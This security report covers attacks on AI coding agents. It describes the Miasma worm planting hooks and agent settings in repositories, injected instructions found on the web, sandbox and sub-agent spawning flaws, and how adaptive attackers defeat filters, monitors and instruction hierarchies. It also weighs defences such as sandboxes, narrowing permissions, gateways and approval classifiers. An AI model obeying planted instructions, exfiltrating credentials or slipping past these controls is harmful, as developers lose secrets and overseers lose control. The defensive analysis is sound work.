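In June 2026, a worm (malware that spreads itself) called Miasma began planting settings for coding agents in other people's repositories. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, by the security company SafeDep, is the most detailed account of this part of the attack. On 3 June, the worm used stolen access to change five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds. A GitHub search found the same pattern in 123 repositories, which SafeDep treats as a minimum because the search covers only some branches and files.

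The planted files were meant to start the malware when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, or ran the project's tests. The malware collected passwords and access keys for cloud services and GitHub, then used them to reach more repositories.

Only the Cursor trigger, one of five, relied on a model following instructions. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run the malware through hooks, and VS Code could run it without any AI agent. Miasma is therefore strong evidence that criminals target the configuration of coding agents, but much weaker evidence about prompt injection.

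SafeDep's account also suggests that opening an affected repository in Claude Code was enough to trigger the attack. Gabay's tests a week later indicate that a new user would first have to trust the folder. A developer who had already trusted an earlier, clean version would not have had that chance to stop the attack.

Microsoft was among the victims. SafeDep found the worm's files in one of the company's Azure repositories, placed there with a contributor's stolen credentials. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* that Microsoft had shut down more than 70 of its repositories while it investigated. OpenSourceMalware cautioned at the time that no one had confirmed that the worm caused the wider shutdown, and suggested that GitHub's automatic enforcement could explain why it happened so quickly. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores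 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*, Microsoft later restored the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content.

The number of developers infected through a coding agent is unknown. Investigators found hundreds of repositories that the attackers had created to hold stolen credentials, so thefts did occur. But the worm was also spreading through 57 malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and investigators can't tell from the stolen credentials which route the malware took. SafeDep had also not confirmed how the attackers first gained access.

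Tenable, another security company, found that a related worm, a version of Mini Shai-Hulud, looks outside the project. It searches the developer's home directory for the files that instruct AI coding assistants and rewrites them. The rewritten instructions can then affect the assistant whenever the developer opens a project. If a harness also loads them into new sub-agents, each sub-agent would start out compromised, but this is an inference. There appears to be no confirmed attack in which someone used a planted instruction file to tell an agent to spawn others.

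### Injection attempts on the public web

The best available count of planted instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a study by academic and independent researchers. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, using an October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies much of the public web. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

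Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Site operators had written 81% of these injections, often to keep AI companies from collecting their content, while comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. The researchers also searched two other sources specifically for injections, which brought the total to 15,387.

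Most injections in the combined set had little to do with taking over an agent. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. In addition, 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to make AI visitors reveal themselves. One injection could count in several groups. Only 157 were meant to make a system run a harmful command, and 13 were meant to extract data.

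Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These percentages don't apply to a coding agent, which has more tools and may read text written specifically for it.

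Google scanned several Common Crawl archives in a similar way. Gemini classified the matches, and people checked the results. Google too found mostly pranks, search engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, and some appeared to be experiments by the site's owner. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could represent very few pages.

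Both scans probably miss the attacks that matter most to a multi-agent system. They search for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, which do not appear in ordinary-looking setup notes like those in the 0DIN repository. Common Crawl also excludes pages behind a login. More importantly, the researchers counted text on web pages, not the agents that read it. Estimating a user's risk would require knowing how many agent sessions encountered hostile text and how many of those ended in harm. No platform operator appears to have published both figures.

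### Agents involved in each case

Disclosures are an even poorer guide to frequency than web scans. Researchers choose which products to examine and usually publish only when an attack works. OpenClaw's three advisories about spawning don't show that it is less safe than a closed product with none, since fewer outsiders can inspect the closed one. But a single confirmed case proves that the weakness existed outside a laboratory, which is enough to justify fixing it.

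| Case | Grade of report | Boundary crossed | Agents involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code settings | Patched flaws | Repository to developer's machine and API key | One |
| Snowflake Cortex Code | Patched flaw | Sandbox to user's machine | Main agent and sub-agent |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-32048 | Patched flaw | Sandboxed parent to unsandboxed child | Parent and new sub-agent |
| Google's repository | Demonstrated on a copy, then fixed | Public submissions to trusted members' agent | Two existing agents |
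| 0DIN's repository | Demonstration | Repository to developer's machine | One |
| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test | Demonstration | Library to agent's instructions | Coding agent and summariser |
| AI Now's library review | Demonstration | Source code to reviewing agent's machine | One |
| Miasma | Attack on real victims | Repository to developer's machine | One or none |

Only the OpenClaw flaws clearly depended on creating a new sub-agent, and the weakness was in how OpenClaw set up that sub-agent. Snowflake's sub-agent contributed to a late warning, but hostile text had not caused it to be created for the attacker's purposes. None of these cases shows the sub-agent spawning trap that Franklin and colleagues describe.

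## Defences that inspect text and messages

The defences in this section apply when an agent reads hostile text and acts on it. They do not cover several of the incidents just described, in which the harness ran hostile settings by itself. Some change how the model treats outside text. Others try to catch the text, or the messages that result from it, before another agent acts on them.

### Ranking instructions by source

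Developers can train a model to weight instructions according to their source. Wallace and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's current hierarchy ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the highest priority. Then

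Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. Taken literally, this rule would let anyone who writes a README add any instruction that doesn't conflict with those above it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which the model should treat tool results as information and not follow new instructions in them.

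Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions that another model wrote, and a program checked which instruction it followed. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection, it rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

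McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over planted text in a tool result only 69.6% of the time. The repository review involves the second kind of conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all the planted text, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of it. When the planted text was an instruction to misreport what a tool had returned, the models resisted in only 45.4% of cases.

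Ranking instructions relies on the label the harness gives each piece of text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that delegation can make text that entered as a tool result look like a user's request. Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly would then give the attacker's text too much weight.

### Marking outside text and adding warnings

Marking puts special delimiters around text to show the model which parts to trust. Lee and Tiwari proposed a similar method for teams of agents, in which messages from other agents are labelled. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that the label significantly reduced the spread of injected instructions.

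The harness can apply such marks accurately because it records which tool returned the text. It can't make the model act on them, since a mark is only text in the same context. Marks can also disappear when a sub-agent summarises marked text, since a label on its report shows which agent wrote it but not where the information came from.

Warnings help some models much more than others. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models resisted planted text 63.4% of the time without a warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's resistance rate from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

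*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer warning. A model studies known attacks and writes a security policy of up to 10,000 characters, which the operator adds to a coding agent's system prompt before the session starts. Across six models, a policy covering all the known threats reduced the share of harmful requests that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. Policies written for a single class of threat reduced it to 14.5%, but the operator would have to know in advance which class to expect.

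With the general policy, models refused on average no more than about 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks. The worst combination of model and policy refused 16.3%. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether agents still completed their ordinary work. Successful attacks fell by 24 percentage points but refusals of harmful requests rose by only about 17, so part of the drop came from agents that tried the harmful task and failed. A policy that makes agents worse at carrying out harmful commands might also make them worse at legitimate ones.

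Whether SkillShield would help against a hostile repository is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues gave the agents harmful requests as tasks. They didn't separately test instructions planted in files or adapt any of their attacks to the policy.

### Filtering what an agent reads

A filter is usually a small classifier that scores each tool result before the agent receives it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness drops the text or stops the task. Filters are easy to install because they don't require changes to the agent or its model.

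*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how 15 filters would behave inside an agent. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service simulation, to get results known to be harmless, then planted instructions in the same data and replayed the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code. The table shows five of the filters. The first two columns use each filter's default threshold, and the other three use a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

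| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
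| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard scored excellently on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent benchmarks without training on either, probably because its training data looked like tool results. A developer who picked a filter by its BIPIA score would have chosen one that misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo.

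PIGuard gave its maximum score to a plain message confirming a password change, and one such false alarm is enough to stop a task. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a repository review. If a sub-agent opens 100 harmless files and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Most filters judge a piece of text without knowing the user's task, and forged records give them no instructions to find.

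### Signing messages between agents

Signing protects messages after they leave an agent. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the recipient uses a matching public key to check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. The software can also attach a record of which agents contributed to the message.

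Signing messages would expose a compromised agent that impersonated another agent, one of the failures Microsoft added to its list in June. But a legitimate reviewer agent misled by a hostile README would go undetected, because it would sign its mistaken report with a valid key. Signatures would also have missed the attack on Google's repository, where the trusted account did post the stranger's request.

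Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signing together with three other defences. Their system has an orchestrator and five agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. The agents process company filings. The researchers made 50 attempts with each of 14 attack vectors on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three models. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. With only protective instructions in the system prompts, the results were:

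- *Direct injection* through the user's input succeeded in 16–22% of attempts across three vectors.
- *Indirect injection* succeeded in 38–48% across four vectors: documents, responses from outside services, altered data formats and tool descriptions.
- *Inter-agent injection* succeeded in 26–36% across four vectors, which included poisoned reports and diverted delegation.
- *Cascading injection* succeeded in 24–32% across three vectors, in which the orchestrator misrouted work, combined corrupted results or failed to stop a compromised task.

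Besides signing, Paul and Nandy added a sanitiser at every boundary between agents to check each message's format and length and look for instructions. They also limited each agent to the tools its role needs and used an anomaly detector to compare the flow of messages with the expected pattern.

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Inter-agent | Cascading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
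| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The tool limits are a permission control that restricts what an agent can do without inspecting the text it reads. Paul and Nandy report that the limits blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but that many attacks succeeded with permitted tools.

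Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but their category figures give about 3.2% when weighted by the number of vectors. They credit signing with stopping three of the four inter-agent vectors. The fourth, in which long messages crowd out the recipient's instructions, had succeeded 28% of the time. If signing did not affect that vector, the category average could not fall below 7%, yet their table lists 2.8%. One of the three vectors that signing supposedly stops also starts with a compromised agent, which could sign its messages validly. The sanitiser checks messages between agents for length and instructions, yet it made no difference to inter-agent attacks.

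Some of the percentages don't fit the stated number of trials either. Four vectors with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4 successes. The researchers may have run trials they don't describe. It is reasonable to accept that different layers stop different attacks, but not to rely on the exact figures until someone repeats the experiment.

Paul and Nandy only partly adapted their attacks. They revised failed attempts to get past the system prompts, but then used a fixed set of attacks that they did not adjust to the four new defences. Their results slide at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML also gave a success rate above 85% for adaptive attackers, but that number comes from a review of other people's research.

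The defences added 225 milliseconds to a typical run, an increase of 4.7%. False alarms could be a bigger drawback. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless inputs, and a typical run has 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of harmless runs would contain at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed.

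### Detecting a compromised agent

Some detectors monitor the whole team of agents. G-Safeguard, for example, treats the agents as points in a network and looks for suspicious patterns in the messages between them. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared G-Safeguard with their own detector, AcMAS, which reads each model's internal activity instead of its messages.

AcMAS first averages the model's activity over harmless runs to get a reference vector μ. When an agent produces a response with activity h, AcMAS computes

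δ = 1 − (h/‖h‖) · μ

and flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. In tests with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, AcMAS wrongly flagged 4–7% of harmless cases. G-Safeguard wrongly flagged 20–26% when the agents worked in synchronised rounds and 45–50% when each worked at its own pace.

Cutting off suspected agents, as G-Safeguard does, can stop a system from finishing its task. On a question-answering task that needed five specialists, only 68% of runs with G-Safeguard produced a final answer, compared with 96% with AcMAS. AcMAS pushes a suspected agent's internal activity back towards normal and lets the agent continue. These percentages include wrong answers, so they don't capture all the lost quality.

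AcMAS needs access to the model's internals, so a developer using Claude Code or Codex with the companies' hosted models could not install it. Xu and colleagues also leave the problem of attackers who adapt to AcMAS for later work. Any detector that waits for an agent to misbehave may act too late. *SAIGuard* (2026) points out that identifying an agent after it has leaked data doesn't recover the data.

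Orchestrators often choose sub-agents by reading their descriptions, which an attacker can write. Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, choose agents without using descriptions. They test every agent on trusted questions and use the results to fit a matrix W. For a new request with numerical representation z, the router computes s = Wz and picks the agent with the highest score. Hostile descriptions hardly ever influenced this router, but they succeeded at least 67.3% of the time against one that read them. Against attackers who altered the request itself, the improvement over another numerical router was only 20%.

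The method suits a fixed team because a sub-agent the orchestrator has just created has no test results. Even a well-chosen agent can later read hostile content.

### Asking a second agent to verify

A verifier is a model that judges another agent's input, output or proposed action. Liu tested two general models as verifiers, giving them the user's request along with each tool result. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 54–78% of the planted instructions on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best filters did. *LLM agents security duality* describes systems in which agents challenge one another's work or a separate inspector checks it.

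Knowing the user's request helps a verifier recognise an action that nobody asked for. Knowing only a sub-agent's assignment helps less, because an action can fit an assignment that the attacker influenced. A verifier also cannot confirm a factual claim without the source, which may be why Wang and Mannby got better results when sub-agents had to quote the original record. Verifiers can also be misled by the same text as the agents they check. In one of the runs with a risky sub-agent, the verifying agent followed the planted instruction and deleted the file too.

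### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including marking, special training and filters, against attackers who adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that mark text or repeat trusted text, the attack success rate rose from about 1% to over 95%.

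PIGuard did somewhat better than the other filters, with an attack success rate of 71%. Given Liu's results, this may be partly because it tends to flag harmless text.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large budgets to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. Defenders can fairly reply that effort matters, because a filter that guarantees nothing may still reduce the number of attacks that get through and make the rest harder to carry out. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and recommend filters as a limited layer that blocks some unsophisticated attacks.

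Guo and colleagues provide the best figures supporting the reply. They paid 127 people to attack models, with bonuses for success, and let them revise their attempts and try again. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% after the instruction-ranking training and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model also checked the answers. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.2%, so an attacker would need roughly 500 attempts per success instead of 67. However, the tasks were of the same types as the training tasks, so these figures probably overstate the trained model's resistance to attack.

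Making attackers try 500 times is most useful on a hosted service, where the operator might notice the failures. An attacker who publishes a hostile repository can often test it in private first and release only the version that works. The extra work may deter some attackers, but it does little to protect a developer who downloads a repository after the attacker has found a version that works.

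## Defences that limit what agents can do

No filter or warning stops every attack, so the defences in this section assume that some planted text will succeed and use code outside the model to limit the harm. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) gives the example of an agent that has no email tool and so can't be tricked into emailing out documents, whatever it reads.

The harness, the operating system or the outside service has to enforce a limit by blocking the action. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" isn't a limit in this sense, because it is only more text in the model's context.

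### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Much of this approach goes back to two publications from 2025. One introduced CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that divides an agent's work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes these as a planner, which decides what to do but never sees the output of tools or outside agents, and a quarantined model, which reads that output but makes no decisions. The other, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out several designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it.

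CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and software checks each tool call against the origin of the data in it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to guarantee in advance how information will move through a plan.

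In the repository review, a CaMeL-style planner would work from the developer's request alone. It would never see the README, so instructions there could not lead it to create a new reviewer. But the planner also couldn't follow up a real clue, such as an odd setup script, unless its plan already allowed for that. The quarantined model could still return a false finding.

Ordinary sub-agents in Claude Code and Codex provide only part of this separation, because the orchestrator still reads their reports and acts on them.

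Other researchers have since enforced rules on tool calls without splitting the agent in two. Muruaga describes one such system, Progent, in which a developer writes rules for each tool. Its current version has a reported attack success rate on AgentDojo of 1.0% with automatically generated rules and 0% with handwritten ones.

### Sandboxes

The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to the running process, so they hold regardless of why the model ran the command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. A compromised agent could send out the developer's keys if its network access were unrestricted, or tamper with the system to regain network access if only the network were restricted.

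As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default. The table shows what Anthropic says happens when a developer turns it on.

| | Default once the sandbox is on | Stricter setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing files | Only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Block further folders |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer | Block personal files outside the working folders |
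| Network | New hosts usually need approval | Refuse every host that isn't on a list |
| Credentials | No special protection | Hide the ones the user lists |
| A command fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside, depending on the permission settings | Turn off retries |
| The sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | Refuse to start |

By default, a sandboxed command in the repository review could read the files that store the developer's passwords, and a misled sub-agent could include those passwords in its report. One remedy is to give the command a placeholder instead of the real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox then inserts the real one into requests to approved hosts. This keeps the credential secret, but a hostile command could still misuse the account through those hosts.

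Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside it, so the sandbox would not have stopped the hooks that Miasma planted. A strict list of approved hosts would probably have stopped the script in 0DIN's demonstration from fetching its payload, unless the payload was on one of them. To isolate everything together, a developer has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

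The sandbox also prevents commands from writing to the project's folders for skills, hooks and sub-agent definitions, so a hostile test script can't add a sub-agent definition. This restriction doesn't protect against a definition that came with the repository. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include AGENTS.md, which the malicious library in NVIDIA's test wrote.

In May 2026, Codex ran by default with network access off and in an operating-system sandbox that typically confined it to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

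### Permissions that narrow with each handoff

A sub-agent should have only the permissions that its parent holds, its role allows and its task needs. If P, R and T are those three sets, the sub-agent's permissions are

C = P ∩ R ∩ T.

Suppose the developer wants the repository's source code read for security flaws, and the orchestrator spawns a reviewer to do it.

| Permission | Orchestrator holds it (P) | Reviewer role allows it (R) | Task needs it (T) | Reviewer gets it (C) |
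| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run its tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contact outside servers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Post from the developer's GitHub account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the company's private repositories | No | Yes | No | No |

If a hostile definition file in the repository defines the reviewer role as allowing everything, R grows, but C is still only permission to read the repository, because the task needs nothing else. This protection disappears if a misled orchestrator also decides what the task needs, since T could then grow until C equals P. The limits in T therefore have to be set from the developer's request before any agent reads the repository. Cai and colleagues' proposed registry checks the parent and the role but has no separate limit for the task. In Muruaga's system,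 whoever starts the session declares the task's limits in advance, and the model can't change them.

If the developer also wants the tests run, C becomes permission to read and run tests. Running tests means running the stranger's code, so the sandbox, not the tool list, has to prevent that code from changing files or contacting outside servers.

A hostile reviewer agent with read-only access can still write a false review. The orchestrator that receives the review has permission to change files and use the network, and the review could lead it to do so. Narrowing the reviewer's permissions doesn't prevent this.

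The developer can reduce this risk by making the orchestrator read-only too. Claude Code's plan mode does roughly this by limiting the main conversation to read-only exploration and keeping sub-agents in plan mode, even if their definitions specify another mode. The developer might still install the code because the sub-agent called it safe in its review. No permission rule can prevent this, since writing the review is the sub-agent's job.

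### What Claude Code and Codex let developers restrict

Neither product computes the full intersection automatically. The table compares Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 with OpenAI's from May, so Codex's current defaults may differ.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting permissions | Parent's permission rules and most of its tools | Parent's sandbox and live approval choices |
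| How to make a reviewer read-only | List only reading tools | Set a read-only sandbox |
| Layers of sub-agents below the main agent | 3 | 1 |
| Agents at once | 20 running sub-agents | 6 open threads |

A sub-agent meant only to read files can end up able to change them. Anthropic describes one sample code reviewer as read-only but gives it the shell, which can change files. The reviewer in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* is a better example because it has only tools for reading and searching. Turning on a sub-agent's persistent memory also enables the tools for writing and editing files, so a reviewer of hostile code should have neither the shell nor persistent memory.

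A definition can also specify a stricter permission mode, which governs when Claude Code seeks approval. Claude Code ignores this setting if the main conversation is in auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, so for many users who set a stricter mode for a reviewer, it will have no effect, though the reviewer's tool list will still apply.

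Codex has a similar exception. OpenAI says that if the developer loosens the sandbox or turns off approvals during a session, Codex applies those choices to new sub-agents, even when the sub-agents' own configuration files are stricter.

Where the developer keeps a definition also matters, because Claude Code gives a project's definition priority over a personal one with the same name. For an unfamiliar repository, it is safer to supply the reviewer's definition when starting the session or through an organisation's managed settings, both of which outrank the project's files.

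Limits on the depth and number of sub-agents mainly reduce waste. If a hostile page leads an orchestrator to keep creating agents, these limits slow it down, although Claude Code sets no limit on the total over a session. The sub-agent spawning trap that Franklin and colleagues describe needs only one agent, one layer down, so neither limit would stop it.

Restricting which agents can spawn sub-agents, and which types they can spawn, is more useful. A Claude Code user can block particular sub-agents, prevent forks or remove the spawning tool. The user can also list the sub-agent types that the main agent may spawn. Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's definition, so a reviewer sub-agent should not have the spawning tool.

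*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a setting, introduced by June, that controls when Codex may delegate. In one mode, Codex spawned sub-agents only when the user requested them in the prompt, and AGENTS.md could not override this. In the proactive mode, Codex could spawn them whenever the system judged it useful. Someone reviewing a stranger's code would want the first mode, but should check how the installed version behaves, because by September local versions could also spawn sub-agents based on instructions in AGENTS.md.

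### Fixing the permitted sequence of calls

Control-flow hijacking works by making a harmful step look like part of the task. Some defences, including LlamaFirewall, use a model to judge whether each call to an agent relates to the user's goal and is likely to further it. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) presents hijacks that got past such checks even when advanced models did the judging.

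Jha and colleagues blame fragile definitions of what counts as fitting the goal, and checkers with access to only part of what is happening. They also argue that a multi-agent system's safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict. The repository review shows why. Suppose a test fails and a message recommends installing a missing package. Installing it relates to the developer's goal and might well further it. A check strict enough to refuse would also block ordinary repairs, while a more lenient one would let in an attacker's package. The checker's input may not even show that the recommendation came from a stranger's file.

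Their alternative, ControlValve, generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents and blocks any call outside it, so it doesn't rely on that judgement alone. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, a defence in ordinary software that stops a program from jumping to instructions its design doesn't allow. ControlValve also generates rules for the context of each call, without needing task-specific examples.

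For a review that only reads code, the graph might let the orchestrator call only a file reader and a report writer. A false error message then couldn't trigger the code-running agent, because the graph has no route to it. The graph would also block a new reviewer proposed by the README, unless it let the orchestrator create agents freely.

The graph helps much less when the task needs the code-running agent. As with the fixed-order AutoGen team, an attacker then only has to change what that agent receives, so ControlValve's protection depends on its context rules. A rule allowing only the project's existing tests would block an extra command, but a rule allowing "whatever is needed to complete the review" would let it through.

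### Bounded Agents

Muruaga combines narrowing permissions with a memory of what the agents have already done. In *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, a gateway outside the model checks every proposed action against six conditions:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the agent's permissions and budget, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
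3. The request belongs to the current task and policy version, so an attacker can't reuse an old one.
4. Any high-impact action has a single-use approval for that exact action.
5. The gateway can record the action before it happens.
6. The action fits the limits that the user declared for the task.

If any condition fails, the gateway blocks the action. An agent's permissions have four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When a parent with permissions S₁ delegates to a role with permissions S₂, the child gets

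S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The first three parts can only shrink, while the list of forbidden combinations can only grow.

The first theorem is that an agent's maximum blast radius, meaning the resources it can still reach within its damage budget, is never larger than its parent's. This is because the child's resources are a subset of the parent's, its budget ceiling is no higher, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child's budget. However, the blast radius can stay the same at every step if nobody sets narrower limits. The theorem also compares agents only along a single line of descent, so it doesn't by itself limit the combined damage from 20 sub-agents of the same parent.

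The second theorem covers actions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as reading a confidential file and then contacting an outside server. Suppose every prohibited outcome requires both action types in at least one pair in X. Then no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome, because the gateway will have recorded the first action of the pair by the time an agent requests the second.

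This proof holds only if someone lists the right pairs and the gateway checks actions one at a time, even when sub-agents work in parallel. A pair is also exempt when the declared task needs both actions, so an agent whose job is to read private files and email people about them has no protection against that pair.

Muruaga tested the system on three sets of simulated attacks. For AgentDojo, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the model were already compromised. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), the test applied the gateway's rules to prepared cases without running a model.

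| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

The 0% results show that the gateway enforces its rules, but not that a developer would write the right rules for a new system. Muruaga wrote separate rules for each set of tasks and corrected unworkable ones before the final runs. Leaving one forbidden pair out of the rules raised data theft on InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%.

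Wrong labels can have the same effect. The remaining 30% of stealthy attacks on ASB came from two data-export tools that the test's classifier had labelled as writing tools. With the correct label, an existing rule would have blocked both. Muruaga attributes these failures to the labels rather than the enforcement, but a company that mislabels a tool would still lose its data.

Most of the direct-harm attacks on InjecAgent got through because they needed only one permitted action. The system checks the type of action, not whether a particular payment or calendar entry is right. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it out in another, since the gateway's memory doesn't carry over between sessions.

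Delegation was tested less thoroughly. AgentDojo uses a single agent, so the evidence about sub-agents comes from 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps, all of which gave the expected result. Muruaga also designed the adaptive attacks, and nobody has reported results from a deployed system.

Across 949 combinations of user task and attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer user tasks when the gateway denied every action that needed approval. It completed 8.6 points fewer when a simulated user approved actions that met every other requirement. With the simulated user, completion barely fell on the travel tasks but fell by 13 points on the Slack tasks.

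An earlier version of Progent with handwritten rules also stopped every attack in a matched test, and it completed about as many tasks in the two areas compared. The evidence therefore supports this kind of enforcement more than Muruaga's particular design.

### Human approval

Asking a person before each risky action works only if the person reads the request. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

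In Anthropic's controlled study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people approving by habit. But habit can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% didn't refuse the command even early on. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

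Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It also reviews sub-agents' actions, and checks their work and final reports before the orchestrator receives them. Anthropic ran this study on its own product, but the gap is large enough that the classifier is probably better than a typical user at catching obvious dangers.

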